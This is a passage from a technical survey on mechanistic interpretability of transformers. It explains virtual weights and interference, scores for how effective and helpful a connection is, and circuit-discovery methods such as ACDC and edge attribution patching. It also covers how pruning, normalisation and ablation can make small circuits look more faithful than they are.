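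Both definitions are expensive to apply. A model with 10 million features would have up to 100 trillion virtual weights between them, and an experimenter would have to optimise all of these together or remove each one in turn. Researchers therefore use cheaper measures that combine a virtual weight V with statistics about when its source s and target t are active:

```
expected residual attribution  =  V · average of aₛ, counted as 0 when the target is inactive
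target-weighted version        =  V · (average of aₛ · aₜ) / (average of aₜ)
```

Here aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the source and the target. Suppose the source has an activation of 5 on 1% of tokens, and the target has an activation of 4 on half of those tokens and on no others. A virtual weight of 0.1 then has an expected residual attribution of 0.0025 and a target-weighted value of 0.5. A virtual weight of 2 between features that are never active together scores zero on both measures. Expected residual attribution makes rare connections look unimportant, while the target-weighted value gives the source's contribution when the target is active.

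In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, researchers found many virtual weights whose source and target were never active together across millions of tokens. They classified these weights as interference without further evidence. Both measures can miss important inhibitory weights. If a weight keeps its target inactive whenever its source is active, the two are never active together, and the weight scores zero however important it is.

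### A transformer with 331 million virtual weights

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) moved from toy tasks to text, training a one-layer transformer on about 98 million tokens of English and code. The model has a residual stream of 256 dimensions, four attention heads and 1,024 MLP neurons. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The transcoder is a second network trained to reproduce the MLP's output using 4,096 features that are easier to interpret. They added the transcoder's error back in, so the expanded model gives exactly the same outputs as the original.

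The inputs of the expanded model are 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions, 5,120 in total. Multiplying these by the numbers of features, heads and output logits shows where the virtual weights come from:

| Source | What the weight affects | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens and positions | Logits, directly | 21 million |
| Tokens and positions | Logits, through attention | 84 million |
| Tokens and positions | Features, directly | 21 million |
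| Tokens and positions | Features, through attention | 84 million |
| Features | Logits | 17 million |
| Pairs of tokens and positions | Where each head attends | 105 million |

All of these derive from the original model's 2.9 million parameters, so they are far from independent of one another.

Turner and colleagues scored virtual weights in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how far a weight moves the model's output probabilities:

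```
effectiveness(w)  =  ½ · average over tokens of Varₚ(a)

for a weight into logit j:
effectiveness(w)  =  ½ · w² · average over tokens of  s² · pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)
```

In the first line, a is the list of what the weight adds to each logit, and Varₚ(a) is its variance across the vocabulary, with each token counted according to its probability p. In the second line, s is the activation of the source. The formula approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, in nats. It uses the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to small changes in the logits.

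If a weight adds 1 to the logit of a token with a probability of 50%, its effectiveness on that input is ½ × 1 × 0.25 = 0.125 nats. For a token with a probability of 3 in ten million, it is about 0.00000015 nats. Effectiveness is averaged over all tokens, including those on which the source is inactive, so a weight from a rarely active source also has a low average.

Effectiveness is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a weight is good or bad. Helpfulness does, because it is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed. Suppose again that a weight adds 1 to the logit of a token with a probability of 50%. Removing the weight raises the loss by 0.62 nats when that token is the right one and lowers it by 0.38 nats when it isn't, so the weight is helpful only if the token is right more than 38% of the time. Almost every weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others, which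 is why it took about a billion tokens to estimate each weight's average. This took too much computation to do for all 331 million virtual weights, so Turner and colleagues estimated helpfulness only for samples of them, though they computed effectiveness for all of them.

### Large weights, effective weights and helpful weights

The stray connection from "IN" to "utions" was the first test case. Sorting the direct weights from "IN" by effectiveness moves "utions" far down the list and puts "T" first and "E" second, both of which often follow "IN" in capitals. Size hardly distinguishes these weights, since the median is about a third of the largest, but their effectiveness varies by ten orders of magnitude. There is no visible gap between effective and ineffective weights.

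Large weights can be helpful or misleading. The largest weights of a feature that responds to Chinese text favour the Chinese full stop and the first bytes of Chinese characters, all of which help. But the largest weights of a feature that responds to the ends of French words favour Arabic script. Across the model, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every magnitude, so a connection's weakness, in the sense of a small weight, is a poor guide to whether it is useful, useless or harmful.

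Effectiveness is a better guide to helpfulness at the extremes. Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights across the full range of effectiveness. The least effective weights had almost no helpfulness, and the most effective were all helpful. Those in the middle were a mix of helpful and harmful. In each of the six groups, the most helpful weight had at least ten times the effect of the most harmful one.

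They then removed virtual weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text:

| Share of virtual weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

Training lowered the loss by 4.94 nats compared with guessing uniformly. Removing 70% of the virtual weights undid about 0.2% of that gain, and removing 85% undid about 1.4%. Removing the smallest weights instead increased the loss much more. Keeping only 1% of the weights, about as many as the original model has parameters, damaged the model badly even when those were the most effective weights.

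In a separate random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had a positive average helpfulness and 12.7% had no effect. The most helpful 2.43% of weights accounted for 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and the most helpful 13.6% accounted for 99%.

Removing 232 million connections hardly changes the model's loss, which is good evidence that most virtual weights are dispensable on ordinary text, even taken together. It also suggests that training makes the strongest effects useful and leaves only small harmful ones.

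But even keeping only 2.43% of the virtual weights leaves about 8 million connections, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model, and keeping 13.6% leaves about 45 million. A circuit explanation with a few dozen connections per behaviour would leave out almost all of them. Turner and colleagues conclude that the model is still dense when described in terms of these tokens and features. They doubt that any better score would change this much, and are more hopeful about finding better units of analysis.

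The averages also hide rare behaviour. Suppose a weight changes the output by 0.08 nats on one token in 100 million and has no effect on the rest. Its effectiveness is 0.08 divided by 100 million, just below the cut-off for the 85% that Turner and colleagues removed. A circuit for a rare behaviour could lose many such connections without visibly changing the average loss. The percentages may also be quite different in large models, since this was one small model whose loss was still falling when training stopped.

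### Why the effects of single weights need not add up

The 90% and 99% figures come from adding up helpfulness scores, each of which describes the effect of removing one weight while keeping all the others. The damage from removing many weights together can be larger or smaller than the sum of their scores.

Removing several weights together can raise the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects, because the loss rises faster and faster as the right token's logit falls. Suppose the right token has a probability of 90%, and two weights each add 2 to its logit. Removing either one raises the loss by 0.49 nats. Removing both raises it by 1.85 nats, nearly twice the sum.

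The triangle shows how the joint effect can be smaller than the sum of the separate effects. When all three features are active, interference from features 2 and 3 reduces output 1 from 1 to 0. Removing either interference weight alone raises the output to 0.5 and lowers the squared error by 0.75. Removing both lowers the squared error by 1 rather than 1.5.

Cancellation can make individual scores even less informative. One feature that Turner and colleagues examined is active on newlines in computer code. It finds them mainly through negative weights, which stop it from responding to other kinds of white space. Its largest positive weights, however, come directly from token positions, which suggests that it detects a token's place in the text. Positions also reach the feature through attention, and the two routes almost exactly cancel, leaving a roughly constant input. Removing one route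 would therefore disturb the feature much more than removing both.

Effectiveness scores have a similar problem to sums of weak inputs. Each score is based on the variance of a single weight's contribution, so adding up the scores leaves out the covariances between contributions. The published cut-offs allow a rough check of how much this matters. The 85% of weights that Turner and colleagues removed had scores adding up to at most 0.052 nats, but removing them raised the loss by 0.070 nats. If the effects were independent and the model's probabilities were accurate, the two numbers should be about equal. The excess suggests that the removed weights tended to push in the same direction, though only modestly. A strong shared signal among 282 million weights could have made the increase in loss thousands of times larger than the sum of the scores.

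The helpfulness scores pass a similar rough test. If the random sample is representative, the helpful weights in the whole model add up to about 6.1 nats and the harmful ones to about −0.5. The net total of 5.7 nats is not far from the 4.94 nats the model gained from training. The estimate is uncertain because a couple of hundred weights in the sample account for most of the total.

If that estimate is anywhere near right, removing all the harmful weights could lower the loss by about half a nat, which would typically make the right token about 60% more probable. Nobody has tried this on the transformer, but *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tried something similar on a version of the toy network with 128 × 128 virtual weights. It criticises scores based on single weights for ignoring joint effects, and instead learns a ranking by setting all but the top-ranked weights to zero and measuring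 the loss. Removing the interference weights in this way gave the toy network a lower loss than it had intact. Rankings from other methods handled the interference weights much less well.

### Whether researchers can ignore interference

Olah and colleagues make a case for leaving interference out when studying what a model has learned to do. Training selects weights for lowering the loss, and interference weights don't lower it. They exist only because the useful weights have to share too few dimensions, and in a larger network without this constraint further training would get rid of them. Someone who wants to know whether a model has learned to deceive its users, say, is looking for something that training has built, and should be able to find it among the real weights. Filtering out the rest would make it much easier to describe what the model does in general. (At present, researchers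 often avoid the problem with attribution graphs, which trace the model's computation on one prompt at a time.)

The case for leaving out interference weights is weaker for unusual inputs. In the network with 100 features in 20 dimensions, about half of the interference weights into any output are positive, and these average about 0.16. An input that activates those 50 or so features at only 0.1 each would push the output up to about 0.8, even though the feature it represents is absent. Such an input practically never occurs in the training data, but an attacker could construct one. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to make a model fail. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) also connects superposition with vulnerability to adversarial examples. Anyone studying robustness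 therefore has to keep the interference weights in.

Olah and colleagues think their argument is probably right in direction but "warrants serious scrutiny", even for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. One of their worries is about the claim that interference would disappear in a larger network. Features found in real models are rarely pure, so a connection that looks like interference may lower the loss slightly and survive further training. The larger network might also learn useful connections that the original never had, and its weights would then no longer describe the original.

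Another difficulty is that the argument applies to weights between features, while many weak connections are between neurons. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studies a toy network that computes the logical AND of pairs of inputs. This is a different network from the 50-neuron one, despite the paper's similar title. Each answer is a weighted sum over many neurons, none of which computes that AND alone. Training found a similar solution even when the weights into the neurons were random and fixed. The weak connections perform the computation, so deleting them as noise would destroy it. According to the paper, real networks are probably less tidy, but the example shows that a connection between neurons can look like noise and still be part of a mechanism.

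Researchers cannot remove a single interference weight from a working model by changing its parameters, because the matrices that produce that weight also produce millions of other virtual weights. They can delete it only from the expanded description, and the rest of the description may have adapted to it. The toy networks with five features in two dimensions, for example, learned negative offsets to cut off positive interference. Without the interference, those offsets would still subtract from the real signal, and an explanation that included only the real weights would give no apparent reason for them.

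## Why circuit discovery misses weak contributions

Researchers increasingly use algorithms to find circuits. These algorithms mostly work on the edges between whole attention heads and MLPs, and they score each edge by its own effect on the output. They leave out edges whose individual effects are small enough, and there may be thousands of these.

### Removing edges one at a time

ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery, automates a search that researchers used to do by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe how it works. The user supplies prompts that elicit a behaviour, a corrupted version of each prompt that doesn't, and a threshold τ. ACDC then works backwards from the output:

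1. It starts with the complete graph as the current circuit.
2. It picks an edge into the component nearest the output and replaces that edge's signal with its value on the corrupted prompt.
3. It measures the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the reduced graph, averaged over the prompts.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than τ, it removes the edge permanently. Otherwise it restores the edge.
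5. It does the same for every other edge into that component, then moves on to earlier components.

The threshold limits each increase in the divergence but not their total. The divergence starts at zero, so its final value is the sum of the increases from all the removed edges:

```
final divergence  =  sum of the increases  <  (number of removed edges) · τ
```

With 32,000 edges and a threshold of 0.001 nats per edge, the divergence is only guaranteed to stay below 32 nats. Guessing uniformly over GPT-2's vocabulary gives a loss of about 11 nats, so the guarantee is useless in practice.

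### A thousand edges below the threshold

Suppose a model choosing between "Mary" and "John" gives "Mary" a logit 5 higher. Two strong edges contribute 1 each to this gap, and 1,000 weak edges contribute 0.003 each, or 3 in total. Corrupting an edge removes its contribution. The threshold is 0.01 nats.

If ACDC tests the weak edges first, removing the first one raises the divergence by 0.00000003 nats and removing the last one raises it by 0.0003. All 1,000 increases are below the threshold, so ACDC removes every weak edge. Removing a strong edge would then raise the divergence by 0.18, so both strong edges stay. The finished circuit has two edges and lacks 60% of the original logit gap.

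If ACDC tests the strong edges first, removing one reduces the gap from 5 to 4 and raises the divergence by only 0.005, so ACDC removes it. Removing the other would add 0.024, so ACDC keeps it. Removing each weak edge then adds at most 0.0008, so ACDC again removes them all.

| | Weak edges tested first | Strong edges tested first |
|---|---|---|
| Edges left in the circuit | 2 | 1 |
| Logit gap (originally 5) | 2 | 1 |
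| Probability of "Mary" (originally 99.3%) | 88% | 73% |
| Final divergence in nats | 0.10 | 0.28 |

The order in which ACDC tests edges matters because the full model is so confident that it can lose part of the gap with almost no change in its output. ACDC is therefore more likely to remove the edges it tests first. Conmy and colleagues tested edges from later components first and found that the order affected the results in one of their experiments. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) calls the order an important setting.

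### Ranking edges by gradient

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all the edges from two forward passes and one backward pass. The backward pass computes gradients, which describe how fast the output changes when a signal changes slightly. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, define the score of an edge as:

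```
score  =  (corrupted signal − clean signal) · gradient at the clean signal
```

Circuit discovery methods average the scores over many prompts, rank the edges by absolute score and keep the top k. In the example above, if the score measures an edge's effect on the logit gap, each strong edge scores 1 and each weak edge scores 0.003. The ranking is correct, but a circuit of 100 edges would have a gap of only 2.3. Recovering 90% of the original gap would take 836 edges.

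The score assumes the output changes linearly as the signal goes from clean to corrupted. Syed and colleagues compared the score with real patching in a small model that completes Python documentation, and found only a weak correlation (R² = 0.27). EAP still recovered known circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. The researchers recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges, but ACDC cannot restore an edge that EAP has discarded.

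EAP's linear approximation is especially misleading when a unit is saturated. Suppose a unit outputs the sum of its inputs, capped at 1. An edge brings it a signal of 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so corrupting the edge lowers the output from 1 to 0. But a slight change to the signal at 3 doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero and EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

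Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, address this with integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the clean and corrupted prompts in several steps and averages the gradients:

```
score  =  (corrupted signal − clean signal) · average gradient over m blends
```

With five steps, the signal to the saturated unit would be 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at 0.6 and 0 at the rest, so the average gradient is 0.2 and the score has a magnitude of 0.6. More steps would bring the score closer to the true effect, which is 1. EAP-IG can also use KL divergence to measure damage, which EAP can't do because the divergence is at its minimum in the intact model and every gradient there is zero.

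Hanna and colleagues tested the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. The circuits from EAP-IG were at least as faithful as those from EAP, though actually patching each edge sometimes worked better than either. The researchers note that even exact scores can lead to a poor circuit, since each score measures the effect of changing one edge while the rest of the model is intact.

### Which methods researchers still use

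All three methods date from before 2025 and are still in use. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, with tasks ranging from indirect object identification to school science questions. Attribution methods, such as EAP, and methods that learn which edges to mask did best on it. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, EAP-IG had the best average. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026) still treated EAP and EAP-IG as the benchmark's two best attribution methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a shared task based on the benchmark did well by combining several methods and by filtering out components with unstable contributions.

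A method can score well on a benchmark without finding good small circuits. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and compute the area under the resulting curve or between the curve and perfect faithfulness. Because the size scale is linear, circuits with up to 1% of the edges cover only 1% of the range, while those with more than half of the edges cover half of it. A method could therefore leave most weak contributions out of its small circuits with little effect on its score.

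EAP-IG can look much worse than ACDC when circuits are small. In a copying task, Bayat Makou and colleagues limited EAP-IG to the number of edges ACDC kept. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the EAP-IG circuits got 2–15% of the answers right, compared with 88–96% for ACDC. EAP-IG needed two to five times as many edges to reach even half the full model's accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that ranking edges independently can select disconnected pieces.

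### How small effects go unnoticed

ACDC and EAP do not use the size of weights, so they avoid the problem that a small weight can have a large effect. Some other methods do rely on coefficient size. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) predict each component's activation from those of earlier components, with a penalty that sets small coefficients to zero. They acknowledge that this penalty removes real small effects along with spurious ones, and describe the result as a conservative map of the strongest dependencies.

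Redundancy is a problem for any test of single edges. Suppose two edges each bring a signal of 1 to the unit that never outputs more than 1. Corrupting either edge alone leaves the output at 1, but corrupting both lowers it to zero. Patching one edge at a time in the intact model would therefore discard both. ACDC would remove whichever it tests first and then keep the other. EAP-IG would give each edge a score of 0.4 in size, because blending whole prompts changes both signals together. This works less well with more edges. If 1,000 edges contribute equally, each gets about a thousandth of the credit and may fall below the cut-off again. The MLPs of GPT-2 small may be a real example of such redundancy. Most of them seemed dispensable for the indirect object task until Wang and colleagues disabled eleven together.

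Opposing effects can also hide an edge. If an edge raises the logit of "Mary" by 1 through one route and lowers it by 1 through another, it scores zero even though both routes matter. The choice of metric can also hide whole components. The indirect object circuit contains "negative" heads, which reduce the logit of the right name. ACDC missed them when Conmy and colleagues used the logit gap as the metric, because removing such a head improves the gap. With KL divergence, under which any change counts as damage, ACDC found them only at very small thresholds. Mueller and colleagues address this by scoring circuits separately on how well they perform and how closely they match the full model.

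Averaging over prompts favours edges that have a small effect on every prompt. An edge that changes the logit gap by 2 on 1% of prompts has an average effect of 0.02, and ranks below an edge that changes it by 0.03 on every prompt. If an edge's effect is 2 on half of the prompts and −2 on the other half, its average effect is zero.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, show how much the choice of prompts can matter. Each of their prompts lists objects in boxes, followed by a question about what one box contains. In a model with 7 billion parameters, a circuit found with questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. If only a few prompts in a dataset were about the eighth object, averaging over the dataset would probably give the edges needed for them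 a low rank. This didn't happen when Rai and colleagues mixed the task half and half with arithmetic in another model. The resulting circuit was faithful to both tasks, but there was no indication that it combined two mechanisms.

Finally, an experimenter may not have enough prompts to distinguish a tiny effect from zero. Suppose an edge changes the logit gap by 0.003 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 across prompts. With 1,050 prompts, the average has a standard error of 0.0031, slightly more than the effect. Detecting the effect four times out of five would take about 8,700 prompts. Filtering out unstable components may help on benchmarks, but it would discard an edge like this one.

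### Seventy-five circuits in five Pythia models

Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC with 1,050 prompts per circuit on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again. The model had to predict the target word next. In the corrupted prompts, other random words replaced the repeated ones. The researchers used words from four frequency bands, plus a mixture of all four, and ran ACDC on three fresh sets of prompts in each of these five conditions, which gave 15 circuits per model and 75 in total.

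They chose one threshold for each model by testing it on the mixed condition:

| Model | Edges in the full graph | Threshold (nats) | Edges kept | Final divergence (nats) | Divergence ÷ threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 1,324 | 0.00158 | 32.9% | 0.24 | 150 |
| Pythia-160m | 11,467 | 0.00063 | 12.2% | 0.28 | 440 |
| Pythia-410m | 80,581 | 0.00025 | 4.3% | 0.29 | 1,160 |
| Pythia-1b | 10,009 | 0.00158 | 9.4% | 0.48 | 300 |
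| Pythia-1.4b | 80,581 | 0.00063 | 2.6% | 0.50 | 790 |

The last column, calculated from the researchers' figures, shows that many small effects added up. No removed edge could add more than the threshold, so a final divergence of 790 times the threshold needs at least 790 contributing edges. This minimum is approximate because the researchers measured the final divergence on separate prompts. ACDC removed about 78,000 edges from Pythia-1.4b, so the average increase per edge was about 1% of the threshold. The table doesn't show whether the divergence came from all of these edges or mainly from the several hundred closest to the threshold.

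A divergence of 0.50 nats is substantial. If the full model were almost certain of the right word, the circuit would give it a probability of about 61%. Accuracy doesn't reflect most of what the removed edges contributed to the probabilities, because the right word would still usually be ranked first. The Pythia-1.4b circuits got 88% of the answers right on average, compared with at least 93% for the full model.

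There was also no clear boundary between edges that matter and edges that don't. Changing the threshold by a factor of 2.5 changed the size of the circuits by a factor of two or three.

### How unselected edges get back in

The researchers then tested the edges that ACDC had chosen in all five conditions, which they call the universal core. They used both the strict, edge-level test and the lenient, source-level test, which also keeps the other outgoing edges of the components involved. The core's accuracy was higher on the lenient test, by amounts ranging from 0.22 in Pythia-70m to 0.85 in Pythia-1.4b.

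Suppose ACDC keeps the edge from head A to head B and removes A's edges to 200 other components. The strict test sends A's clean signal to B and its corrupted signal to the other 200. The lenient test sends the clean signal to all 201, which restores the removed edges. Components in Pythia-1.4b have almost 200 outgoing edges on average. If the core's edges came from 200 different components, the lenient test would keep about 40,000 edges, or half the graph.

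In Pythia-1.4b, the core's accuracy was 0.12 on the strict test and about 0.97 on the lenient one. Most of this difference could have come from edges that ACDC chose in only some conditions, rather than from weak edges. The complete circuits, which include those edges, reached 0.88 on the strict test. In models above 70 million parameters, keeping the edges chosen in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the complete circuits' accuracy.

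Subtracting the complete circuit's strict score from the core's lenient score gives a better measure of what rejected edges contribute. The difference is about 0.09 in Pythia-1.4b and 0.10 in Pythia-70m, and it seems to come from edges that ACDC left out. Bayat Makou and colleagues made this comparison only for the core and only on the copying task, so the size of the difference may not apply elsewhere. They recommend reporting the strict score and treating the lenient one as an upper bound.

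### The case for thresholds

The main argument for testing edges one at a time against a threshold is that it takes less computation. Testing every pair of edges in GPT-2 small would take about 528 million experiments, and testing larger groups would take far more. The 75 Pythia circuits took about 736 hours on graphics processors even with single tests. EAP needs only three passes through the model for each pair of prompts.

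Methods that use thresholds also tend to find components that researchers had already identified in other ways. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and an earlier manual study had found all 68. But manual studies rely on similar patching experiments, and Conmy and colleagues concede that these studies probably miss important edges. The agreement therefore supports the shared edges but is little evidence that the edges missing from both results are unimportant.

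Bayat Makou and colleagues offer a more independent test. They trained small transformers on two rules, copying a word from the prompt and recalling an answer memorised in training, with the first token determining which rule applied. In six models, ablating the attention heads damaged copying and ablating the MLPs damaged recall. This confirmed, before any circuit search, that the rules used different components. ACDC then found clearly different circuits for the two rules. Each circuit chose correctly between the two rules' answers 99.9% of the time on its own rule, but only 58% on the other.

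The Pythia circuits passed two further checks. Each beat 100 random sets of edges of the same size. Corrupting only the chosen edges cut accuracy to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to at most 0.44% for the rest. The rejected edges could adjust the model's probabilities and add a few correct answers, but the model could not do the copying task with them alone.

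## What it shows when a small circuit reproduces a behaviour

When a few per cent of a network's connections get nearly all the answers right, as in the Pythia study, it is tempting to conclude that those connections are how the network does the task. The argument has two premises:

1. The circuit still gives the right answers when the rest of the network is ablated.
2. If ablating part of a network does no damage, that part contributes nothing to the behaviour.

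It follows that the circuit is the mechanism behind the behaviour, and that researchers can ignore everything else.

The second premise fails even in a model with six connections. Suppose they add 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 0.5, 1.7 and 0.8 to the logit gap between "Mary" and "John", for a total of 6. The first three add up to 3, and so do the last three. The model still answers "Mary" with either half ablated, so the remaining half could be mistaken for the whole mechanism, although it supplies only half of the gap.

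A measurement showing that a small circuit reproduces a behaviour may well be correct, but the circuit can get the right answers in isolation by a method that the intact network doesn't use. This is a particular worry when an algorithm has searched through a huge number of possible circuits for one that works.

### Transformers trained with mostly zero weights

Some of the simplest circuits in language models come from models that OpenAI researchers designed to be easy to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron has few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

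They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, a pruning algorithm learned which nodes to keep. Each node is very small, such as one neuron or one channel of an attention head, and each edge is a single nonzero weight. The algorithm minimised the task loss plus a penalty for every node it kept, and it froze deleted nodes at their average activation over the training data. The target loss was usually 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer. Circuits from dense models with a similar training loss had to be about 16 times larger to reach the same task loss.

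The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP detects opening quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, 32 of which the circuit leaves out. A circuit that counts nested brackets is less isolated. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The researchers left another 59 nodes out of their description, and those nodes have 1,217 more edges.

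Besides measuring the pruned model's accuracy, Gao and colleagues ablated only the circuit's nodes, and performance on the task collapsed. They also used the bracket circuit to predict mistakes. The circuit represents nesting depth as an average over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the average, and an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should raise it. Both kinds of input caused the intact model to make mistakes, and the long lists did the same to dense models of similar ability. These successful predictions are better evidence than the pruned model's accuracy because they concern the intact model on inputs that were not used in the pruning.

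The researchers don't claim that their circuits are fully faithful. A stricter standard, causal scrubbing, requires a circuit to also work under resample ablation. In early experiments, this was much harder to achieve than good performance under mean ablation. They defend mean ablation by arguing that an unnatural state should harm a network's performance far more often than help it. That is plausible for a random ablation, but the pruning algorithm searches for the exceptions. It had many chances to find them, because the researchers tuned its settings over 256 runs for each combination of model and task.

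### A circuit for a task the model doesn't do

In February 2026, Drori published a replication that mostly used zero ablation, on models trained on short stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked interpretable. Drori then checked whether they matched what the intact models were doing.

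One of his tasks was to continue a sentence that begins with "when" and a name, such as Leo or Mia, with the right pronoun. A circuit of about 10 nodes could do this with low loss. He then replaced the right answers with nonsense, making the target "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. With about 30 nodes, the pruned model had a loss below 0.05 on this task, which means it typically gave the nonsense answer a probability of more than 95%. Pruning cannot change a weight, so deleting nodes was enough to create a behaviour that the original model never had.

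The model already represents whether a name is male or female, because the real task requires it, so the pruned circuit for the nonsense task only had to connect that information to the wrong words. Drori finds it somewhat reassuring that this took about three times as many nodes. Still, someone who saw only the 30-node circuit and its loss would have good reason to think it was a real mechanism. Drori also cites earlier work in which similar masking methods achieved good results on vision tasks using networks with random weights, which had no learned mechanism to find.

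He then compared individual nodes before and after pruning. The pronoun circuit uses a single attention head. In the intact model, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name. In the pruned model, it attends equally to every token, because pruning removed all the nodes that steer its attention. It still works because the remaining nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to anything else. In other circuits, some nodes changed their meaning:

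- One node was active on male names in the intact model, but had negative activations on female names in the pruned one.
- At the end of a sentence, another node indicated the sex of the first person mentioned, but only after pruning.
- A third distinguished questions from other sentences, again only after pruning.

Drori's last test used prompts that hadn't been used for pruning. The task was a simplified version of indirect object identification, in which "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" should continue with "him". Every prompt used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the pronoun to the first name or by choosing the pronoun for the opposite sex to the second name. These rules give different answers only when both people are the same sex. For "when Mia was at the store, Rita urged", the first rule gives "her" and the second gives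 "him". The intact model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on such prompts, so it can't have been relying mainly on the second rule.

He ran the pruning algorithm 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs reached a loss below 0.15 on the original kind of prompt. On same-sex prompts, the behaviour of these 77 circuits varied widely. Many gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero, which suggests that they contained only the second rule. No one could have detected these differences from the task loss, which was low for all 77 circuits.

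### How rescaling amplifies a small circuit

Drori also found that layer normalisation can make pruned models appear not to need many small contributions. Layer normalisation rescales the residual stream to a standard size before it enters a component, and a final normalisation comes before the logits. If pruning shrinks the stream, this final step scales up whatever is left.

Suppose 100 nodes each write 0.1 in the direction that favours the right pronoun, for a total of 10. The network also writes a vector of length 100 in unrelated directions, so the whole stream has a length of about 100.5. Normalisation divides by this length, and we can let the logit gap be 40 times the result. Now suppose pruning keeps 5 of the 100 nodes and 5% of the unrelated vector:

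| | Amount in the right direction | Divided by | Logit gap | Probability of the right pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 10 | 100.5 | 4.0 | 98% |
| Circuit with 5 nodes | 0.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 98% |
| The same circuit with the original scale | 0.5 | 100.5 | 0.2 | 55% |

The circuit has lost 95% of the signal, but its output is the same because the signal makes up the same proportion of the stream. In the last row, the experimenter divides by the length measured in the intact model, and a circuit would then need 46 of the 100 nodes to reach a loss of 0.15.

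In Drori's models, the stream just before the final normalisation was indeed smaller after pruning. To test his explanation, he ran the intact model on each batch, recorded the scale at every normalisation step and used these values in the pruned model. The circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. This result is the closest these experiments come to showing that small circuits discard a real diffuse contribution, but Drori inferred it from the sizes of the stream and the circuits and didn't measure the individual writes.

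Freezing the scales made circuits from a larger model generalise better to same-sex prompts, but it made circuits from a smaller model generalise worse. Drori thinks freezing is right in principle. He suggests the mixed result might partly reflect lucky or unlucky settings, since he used the same tuned settings for all 100 runs of each model and task.

Gao and colleagues' method includes another step that can amplify a weakened signal. After pruning, they fitted a scale and an offset to the final logits because the pruned models' probabilities were often badly calibrated. They say they don't know whether this is justified. In the example above, multiplying the logits by 20 would turn the gap of 0.2 back into 4, even with the original normalisation scales.

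The researchers also rescaled two nodes by hand to simplify the bracket circuit. In one case, attention layers 2 and 3 both wrote the nesting depth to the same dimension of the residual stream, so they removed the second write and enlarged the first. They had checked that the second write was largely redundant. Replacing it with a linear function of the first raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.0007 nats, while deleting it raised the loss by 0.004. They warn that rescaling without such checks can hide superposition.

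### Ablations that cancel each other out

Lucius Bushnaq, who works on methods for splitting a network's weights into simpler components, reported similar problems in a comment on Drori's post. In his experience, zero or mean ablation of many nodes in a very large graph can give almost any result with very few nodes left. One can do this by choosing to ablate nodes that matter but whose effects cancel out in the right way.

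For example, suppose a circuit contributes 3 to a logit gap, and two nodes outside it contribute 5 and −5. Ablating both nodes leaves the gap at 3, so the circuit appears complete. Ablating only the first would change the gap to −2 and flip the answer. The network depends on the balance between these nodes, but a test that always ablates them together can't detect this. Bushnaq recommends ablating random or deliberately unfavourable subsets instead.

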